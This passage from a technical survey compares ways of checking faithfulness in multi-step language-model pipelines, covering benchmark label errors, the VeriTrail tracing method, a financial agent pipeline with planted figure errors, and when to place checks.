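Some of those 66 shared errors may not be errors, because the human labels can be wrong or debatable. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They used other models as judges to pick out cases where a model disagreed with the benchmark's label but its reasoning looked sound, then examined those 344 cases by hand. They judged the label wrong in 117 cases, the model wrong in 68, and the other 159 ambiguous.

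At least 6.7 percent of the examples had wrong labels and 9.1 percent had no clear answer. These rates don't carry over to the full benchmarks, because the researchers had already filtered out many unverifiable or trivial claims. Even when the researchers looked carefully at the disputed examples, they initially agreed on only 52.4 percent.

The ambiguity arose because documents left out context, words had more than one meaning, and some verdicts depended on outside knowledge, such as whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United. Other verdicts depended on rounding, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000".

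Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised o1's score without worked examples from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's score rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and its rank fell from second to fifth. The labels therefore probably account for part of the gap between today's best checkers and a perfect score, and the leaderboard's top five, all within about a point of each other, could easily change places. More accurate models can't remove this limit because, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou note, labels that record the majority view provide no standard for deciding who is right.

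Yanaka and colleagues found a case of this that matters for chains. When the first sentence was like "Someone believed that a man is jumping off a low wall", only 44.9 percent of their human judges' answers matched the textbook one, which is that the sentence does not show that a man is jumping a wall. A checker trained on such judgments would often accept a step that drops "someone believed that". A builder whose sources contain reported claims has to decide whether that is acceptable, write the decision into the instructions for the labellers and the checker, and test the checker on examples of that kind.

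## Whether to check against the previous step or the original source

A builder also must choose whether the checker compares each text with the previous step's output or with the original source. The two comparisons can give different results for the same sentence.

### How the two checks can disagree

| Do all the steps follow from their inputs? | Does the source support the final text? | Example |
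|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Of 412 adults with moderate asthma, 96 completed a year, and their attacks fell by 30 percent." |
| Yes | No | "Customers could not enter after noon", from a step that never received the words about the side entrance |
| No | Yes | A fusion of S1 and S2 adds that the trial took place in Norway, which another sentence of the report states |
| No | No | "Among 412 adults with moderate asthma, attacks fell by 30 percent." |

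The verdicts in the table use ordinary support. Strict entailment rules out the second row, as the induction proof shows. A fallible checker can also produce the second row by passing a bad step.

A step can pass even though an earlier one failed. If a fusion step writes 421 in place of 412, a compression step that copies 421 has followed its input exactly. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call this an "accumulation error". In their method, a language model lists the earlier steps that each step of a mathematical solution depends on, then checks each step for consistency with those premises alone. Software follows the links to mark every valid step that rests on a faulty one. This method identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than showing the model everything written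 so far. Short comparisons therefore seem to make checkers more accurate as well as reduce the computation needed. Unlike a purely local check, following the links carries each failure forward, much as ARES does with probabilities.

Benchmarks label such steps differently. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, labels a step correct if it merely restates an earlier error, but wrong if it uses the error to reach a conclusion. The copied 421 would be labeled correct under that rule, but Mukherjee's group would mark it as an error. Step-accuracy figures from different benchmarks may therefore not be comparable.

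The final text can still be faithful after a failed step, either because a later step drops the unsupported detail or because the detail happens to be in the source, as in the third row. Whether the third row counts as faithful depends on what "the source" includes. Metropolitansky and Larson compare a final text only with the source texts it was derived from, directly or through earlier steps. By that standard, the Norwegian detail is unfaithful if the sentence about Norway was never an input to any step.

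Cases like the third row are common in practice. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited six agents that search the web in several rounds and then write a report. If the documents cited for a claim didn't support it, their checker searched everything else the agent had retrieved. Depending on the agent, 7 to 21 percent of claims were supported only by documents other than those cited, and 10 to 15 percent had no support in anything retrieved. The 100 tasks were chosen for being difficult in this respect, so typical rates are probably lower. A check of only the cited documents could not have distinguished wrong citations from invented claims. *TRACER* (2026) points out that tool-using agents can likewise reach a correct answer through unsupported reasoning or irrelevant observations.

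### How VeriTrail works

VeriTrail, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed, checks a finished text by working backwards through the chain. It needs a graph that records every text in the process and which texts each step received. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A separate tool splits the final text into self-contained claims. VeriTrail breaks each claim into its parts, because a claim has support only if every part does.
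2. A language model reads the texts that the last step received, divided into numbered sentences. It returns the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false, and summarises them. Software discards any number that matches no sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation.
3. The model gives a verdict of "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". If it found no evidence, the verdict is "Not Fully Supported".
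4. VeriTrail moves back a level. After a supported or inconclusive verdict, it looks only at the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After an unsupported verdict, it looks at the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
5. The process ends when it has finished with the source or when it has produced q unsupported verdicts in a row, in which case the claim fails.

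To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim had full support before it finally failed, and names the stage that produced the evidence for that round. If the claim failed from the start, VeriTrail names the final step. If some early verdicts were inconclusive and none found the claim supported, it can't name a stage.

Suppose the fusion step in the asthma program adds the claim that the trial took place in Norway, and the compression step keeps it. In the first round, the fused sentence supports the claim. In the second round, S1 and S2 don't support it, so VeriTrail correctly traces the error to the fusion step. If the compression step had added Norway instead, the claim would have failed in the first round.

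Each round compares the final claim with an earlier text, rather than comparing intermediate texts with each other, so VeriTrail doesn't assume that a claim supported by one text is also supported by that text's sources. In the shop example, the sentence about the locked front doors supports "Customers could not enter after noon", but the next round reaches the original sentence, which refutes that claim. The final verdict is therefore right. The stage named as the source of the error is less helpful, because a developer checking it would find the accurate sentence "The shop locked its front doors at noon". The mistake is in what the next step inferred from that sentence.

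When q is 1, one failure at any level ends the search, so VeriTrail can reject a claim without checking the source. It would then reject a claim that first appears in the last step, even if the source supports it. With a higher q, such a claim could still pass.

### What the tests found

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that keep every intermediate text. The first contains 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, made by summarising summaries. The second contains 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG produced the news answers. In this process, a model extracts people, things and relationships from the articles, writes reports on groups of them, drafts partial answers from the reports and merges those into a final answer. Based on human annotation and matches with earlier human labels, 14 percent of the book claims and 26 percent of the news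 claims were unsupported.

The strongest baseline searched the source for the passages most similar to a claim and gave them to the same model, GPT-4o, for a verdict. In two others, a model read the whole source at once, or as much as would fit. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Macro-F1, books | Macro-F1, news | Unsupported claims caught, books | Unsupported claims caught, news | Supported claims passed, books | Supported claims passed, news |
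|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 89.8 | 82.8 | 76.2 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 70.8 | 55.9 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Similarity search | 69.6 | 75.1 | 69.8 | 57.5 | 83.3 | 90.5 |
| MiniCheck | 62.2 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 43.3 | 77.7 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 61.1 | 49.8 | 31.2 | 70.1 | 90.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 60.7 | 62.9 | 17.7 | 29.1 | 98.7 | 93.8 |

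At q = 3, VeriTrail had the highest macro-F1 on both datasets. Its lead over similarity search came almost entirely from raising fewer false alarms, because the two methods caught similar shares of the unsupported claims. Giving a model the whole source worked badly. With the entire book in the prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini caught fewer than one in five unsupported claims. Newer models may read long texts better, but builders should test this before replacing a search with one very long prompt.

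The choice of q matters as much as the choice of method. Of every 100 claims in the book summaries, about 14 are unsupported. With q = 1, VeriTrail flags about 12 of them, along with 15 supported claims. With q = 3, it flags about 10, along with 3 supported claims. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms, while a news service that summarises thousands of articles a day might not. On both datasets, macro-F1 is higher with q = 3, but balanced accuracy is higher with q = 1.

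More rounds also give the checker more chances to accept a bad claim, as resampling does in a repair loop. On a subset of seven news questions, macro-F1 fell from 80.7 at q = 1 to 76.9 at q = 3 and 74.6 at q = 5. At q = 5 the search always reaches the source, but it caught only 45.5 percent of unsupported claims, so reaching the source doesn't by itself make a check strict. On the full news dataset, however, q = 3 scored higher than q = 1, so the best setting for news is uncertain.

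With GPT-4o, VeriTrail cost $0.90 per claim for books and $1.22 for news at q = 1, rising to $1.20 and $2.12 at q = 3. Similarity search with 15 passages per claim cost about $0.12 for books and $0.04 for news, while human annotation cost about $1.65 and $2.41. News answers averaged 28 claims, so checking a whole answer at q = 3 would cost nearly $60. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, VeriTrail cost $0.09 per claim for books and $0.14 for news at q = 1, and it still outperformed similarity search using the same model. VeriTrail keeps the cost down by skipping most of the graph. At q = 3, it checked 47 percent of the texts behind a book summary but only 1 percent of those behind a news answer.

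### Where errors arose, and what tracing contributed

Most of the unsupported claims that VeriTrail caught seem to come from errors made before the final step. In the book summaries, it traced 20 percent of the errors to the summaries of single passages, 47 percent to the summaries of those summaries, and 32 percent to the final step. In the news answers, the largest source was the reports on groups of people and things, at 41 percent, followed by the final answer at 22 percent. Checking only the final text against the last step's inputs would therefore miss about two thirds of these errors in the book summaries.

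These shares are VeriTrail's own estimates, because the human labels cover whether a claim is faithful but not where an unfaithful one went wrong. VeriTrail produced similar distributions with different models and settings. This consistency is reassuring, but every version would make the same mistake on a chain like the shop example.

It is tempting to credit the tracing for VeriTrail's better scores. To find out, the researchers built a hybrid that still worked backwards through the graph but used similarity search to find evidence. These are the macro-F1 scores on a subset of the data, with q = 1 and the best of three settings for each method that used search:

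| Works backwards through the graph? | How it finds evidence | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Language model | 69.2 | 81.2 |
| Yes | Similarity search | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| No | Similarity search | 66.6 | 72.2 |

With the same kind of search, tracing raised the score by 5.5 points on the news answers but lowered it by about 5 points on the books, so VeriTrail's advantage on the books came from having a language model choose the evidence. The percentages imply that the book subset contained only 31 unsupported claims, so the sizes of these effects are unreliable. The hybrid also stopped at the first failure. On the books it passed only 67 percent of supported claims, compared with 81 percent without tracing, and a higher q might have let it pass more.

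The test did not include a language model that chooses evidence directly from the source, without tracing. Such a model might do as well as VeriTrail on a single book, but on a collection of 1.19 million tokens it would take a lot of computation, since the model would have to reread everything for each claim. Tracing may be useful mainly because it narrows the search and helps show where an error began, even if it doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

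### Planted errors in a financial pipeline

VeriTrail looks for errors once the text is finished. Singh and Pawar (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Snowball* that this is too late. They built a chain of four language-model agents that answer questions about company accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text.

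The experimenters altered 346 figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an increase of 8.3 percent from the false figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer approves the report because it is consistent and the reviewer has no filing to compare it with.

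Two detectors checked each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which had no source documents and could only look for figures that seemed suspicious. The other was a program that matched numbers against reference data.

| Text examined | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by number matching |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

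The decline for GPT-4o reflects how plausible the errors looked, not how well a checker compares texts. Four other models that examined the researcher's text in the same way caught 71 to 98 percent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts. A company's costs could plausibly have been 15 percent higher, so the text contains no sign of the error. A better model catches more of the implausible figures, but no model can reliably recognise a plausible wrong figure without the filing.

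Part of the decline may also be harmless, because later agents leave things out and an error that is no longer in the text can't be detected. In a further experiment without any checks, 92.2 percent of the planted errors remained in the analyst's text but only 65.9 percent in the writer's.

That experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements. One had no checks, one ran the number matcher after the reviewer, and one ran it at each of the three handovers and passed corrections to the next agent.

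| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors replaced with the right figure | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports with no planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The results don't support a conclusion as general as Singh and Pawar's, which is that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all.

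### What the handover checks tested

The handover checks compared every agent's text with reference data, so they were source checks. A local check on the analyst would have compared its work with the researcher's text, which already contained the $71.2 billion figure. The analyst would have passed if its arithmetic was correct, and a writer would have passed if it accurately reported the analyst's figures.

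The first handover is an exception because the researcher's input is the filing itself, so checking against the input is the same as checking against the source. Local checks at every step would therefore have had a good chance of catching these errors, but only at the first step. If the checker missed an error there, the later local checks would not have caught it.

The end check could flag errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it to act on the flags. Its 2.3-point advantage over no check and its higher quality score must therefore be chance variation between runs. The experiment compares correction with no correction at least as much as it compares early checks with late ones. A fairer end check would have sent the flagged figures back to the writer along with the correct figures. In the earlier experiment, the number matcher detected 67.1 percent of the planted errors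 in the final text, so such a check would have had many errors to send back.

The three handover checks missed many of the same errors. They caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the 346 planted errors. If their misses were independent, at least one check should have caught

1 − (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent. The measured figure was 76.9 percent. Adding the second and third checks raised the share caught by only 1.5 points over the first check alone. An error that the first check missed, perhaps because the text wrote the number in an unusual format, was likely to escape the others as well. The researchers themselves compare the product, 10.6 percent, with the 16.2 percent of errors that survived. But the product predicts how many errors every check would miss, and that figure was 23.1 percent. Some of the missed errors evidently disappeared without help.

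The low rate at the third check is also misleading, though the researchers take it to mean that nearly 90 percent of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. Only 24.6 percent of the planted errors were still in the writer's text when that check ran, because earlier corrections had removed most of the others. The check caught 10.7 percent of the original total, which is up to 43 percent of the errors that remained.

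The experiment also doesn't show that the first check would have been enough, because nobody ran the pipeline with that check alone. The first check flagged 75.4 percent of the errors, but 70.2 percent were still in the analyst's text afterwards. The large drop came at the next stage, after a second round of corrections.

In about a third of the cases the handover checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one didn't replace it, which left gaps in the report. The quality judge scored only internal consistency, so it penalised the gaps and gave no credit for accuracy. Only 1 in 266 interventions was a false alarm, but that rate is for matching numbers to within 2 percent, and prose requires entailment checkers, which wrongly reject far more.

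### When to check and what to check against

The two studies seem to disagree about end checks because one measured how many errors survived and the other measured how many were detected. In the financial study, an end check made almost no difference to the number of surviving errors. VeriTrail caught 71 percent of unsupported claims in book summaries after the summaries were complete, but it doesn't correct the errors it detects, so it would also have reduced the number of surviving errors by close to zero. The financial end check might have done quite well on a measure of detection.

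When to check and what to check against are separate choices. The financial experiment varied when checks ran but always compared against reference data. VeriTrail always runs at the end and varies how far back it checks. Neither study tested a system that checks each step only against that step's inputs.

Research on agents suggests that checking steps one at a time helps locate errors more than it helps detect them. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 records of agents at work, averaging 7.6 steps each, and defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified that step in 41.1 percent of the faulty records. When three models received the records one step at a time instead of all at once, their average success rate at finding the responsible step rose from 24.3 to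 36.6 percent. Their ability to tell faulty records from sound ones barely changed, and GPT-5's fell slightly, from an F1 of 70.2 to 68.5. Reading step by step also used nearly three times as many input tokens. The dataset excludes records on which four models all agreed, so ordinary cases are probably easier.

Some evidence from outside finance supports checking early. In the deep-research audit, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to later ones in Google's and OpenAI's agents arose in the first third of the process. But Zhan and colleagues found few such knock-on errors among planned actions, only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of which looked reasonable but rested on an earlier unsupported claim. In an open-source agent from Salesforce, the final third contributed a larger share of the errors. A builder should find out where a particular system fails before putting most of the checks at the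 beginning.

Sometimes the previous step is the only thing to check against. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, describe an agent system that had to look for anomalies in an industrial chiller's water flow. The detection tool returned nothing, but the last agent reported that anomalies had been detected. No document contains the right answer, so a reader of the final report couldn't have noticed the error. Comparing the last step with its empty input reveals it.

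A judge that reviews a whole record can easily miss this kind of mismatch between steps. The same researchers compared a language-model judge with human reviewers on 225 records. In the 141 that both considered faulty, the judge missed 15 of 19 errors of logic and 10 of 13 references to something that never appeared in the record, but only 13 of 91 procedural errors, such as skipping a required step. The numbers for the harder types are small, but they suggest that an overall verdict cannot replace comparing each step with what it received.

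### Comparing the options

| Policy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step against its inputs | Unsupported additions, at the step where they enter | Chains that break although every link passes; lost context | A short check after every step, and many false alarms in large systems |
| Final text against the whole source | Unsupported claims, however they arose | Evidence that is scattered or hard to find; where the error began | A search or a very long prompt for every claim |
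| Final text against its leaves | Most breaks in the chain | Context that never entered the chain | One short check per sentence, plus a reliable trace |
| Each step and the final text | Most of what either check catches alone | Errors that both checks miss | The cost of both |
| Re-grounding without checks | Nothing, though it prevents some errors | Any error that still gets through | Longer inputs for the steps that see the source |

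None of these policies catches omissions unless the builder adds a separate check for coverage.

Local checks suit systems that reuse their intermediate texts. In the news dataset, GraphRAG wrote about 111,000 texts before anyone asked a question, and all 20 answers drew on that collection. Each new question added only about 80 texts, so a builder could check the shared collection once and reuse the results for every question. Checking every text once with a cheap decision model such as Jev would cost less than $6 in total. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. A checker that wrongly rejects 10 percent of good texts would reject about 11,000 if the whole collection were faithful. People could not review that many, so the system would need an automatic response, such as replacing each rejected text with the original passage.

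Checking the final text against the source is the most direct test of faithfulness, and anything more complicated is hard to justify when the source is only a few pages. In a long source, though, the model can miss relevant evidence. VeriTrail, for example, wrongly rejected the claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the connected stories of three women. The connections are subtle and spread through the whole book, so the model didn't find enough evidence. An intermediate summary that had already gathered the connections could have supported the claim.

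For programs like those of GenerationPrograms, checking each final sentence against its leaves is a good compromise. A sentence usually has only a few leaves, so the comparison is about as short as a local check. It would catch the change from "62 percent" to "nearly all", which no step-by-step check would. It wouldn't catch the allegation about hidden deaths if the sentence that introduced it as an allegation was never a leaf. Including the source sentences next to each leaf would often fix that without making the comparison much longer.

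This policy depends on a reliable trace, which many agents lack. An agent may also paraphrase evidence, store it in memory or pass it to another agent before using it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes reliably tracing single claims through long runs as an open problem. Without a reliable trace, a builder may have to search the original documents for each final claim.

Re-grounding changes what a step writes instead of testing it. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes a system that adds passages from the source whenever it merges summaries. It selects the passages by extracting key sentences, by searching with the summaries as queries, or by following references in the summaries. With Llama 3.1 models, this made the final summaries more faithful than merging summaries alone. The summaries being merged were still useful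 because they kept the final summary comprehensive. The gain from adding passages is consistent with the re-grounding experiments on mathematics problems.

Re-grounding also changes the local check, because each step is now checked against both the previous text and the source. The source can supply a qualifier that the previous text lost, but the two may contradict each other. If the previous text has 421 where the source has 412, a checker could accept either figure. Strict entailment doesn't prevent this, because contradictory premises entail everything. The builder has to tell both the writing model and the checker that the source takes priority, or check against the source alone.

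Whatever the policy, the system should start the checks rather than leave them to the agent. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents followed only 6.2 to 13.6 percent of their editing turns with a recognisable check before editing again or finishing. The paper tests several alternatives, including reminders during the work, a gate that reopens the work when the agent tries to finish, and a separate critic model. A gate or a critic can send the work back for revision, which the end check in the financial pipeline couldn't do.

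For a long chain whose output matters, the evidence favours using both comparisons. Builders should prioritise local checks at steps that read the source directly or write texts that many later steps will use, because errors there spread furthest. They should then check every claim in the final text against the source while there is still time to correct it. If a claim fails this check even though all its steps passed, the builder should look for a lost qualifier or an inference that doesn't hold across several steps, rather than assume that some step wrote something false. If a step failed but the source supports the final claim, the text can stay as written, though its citations probably need correcting.
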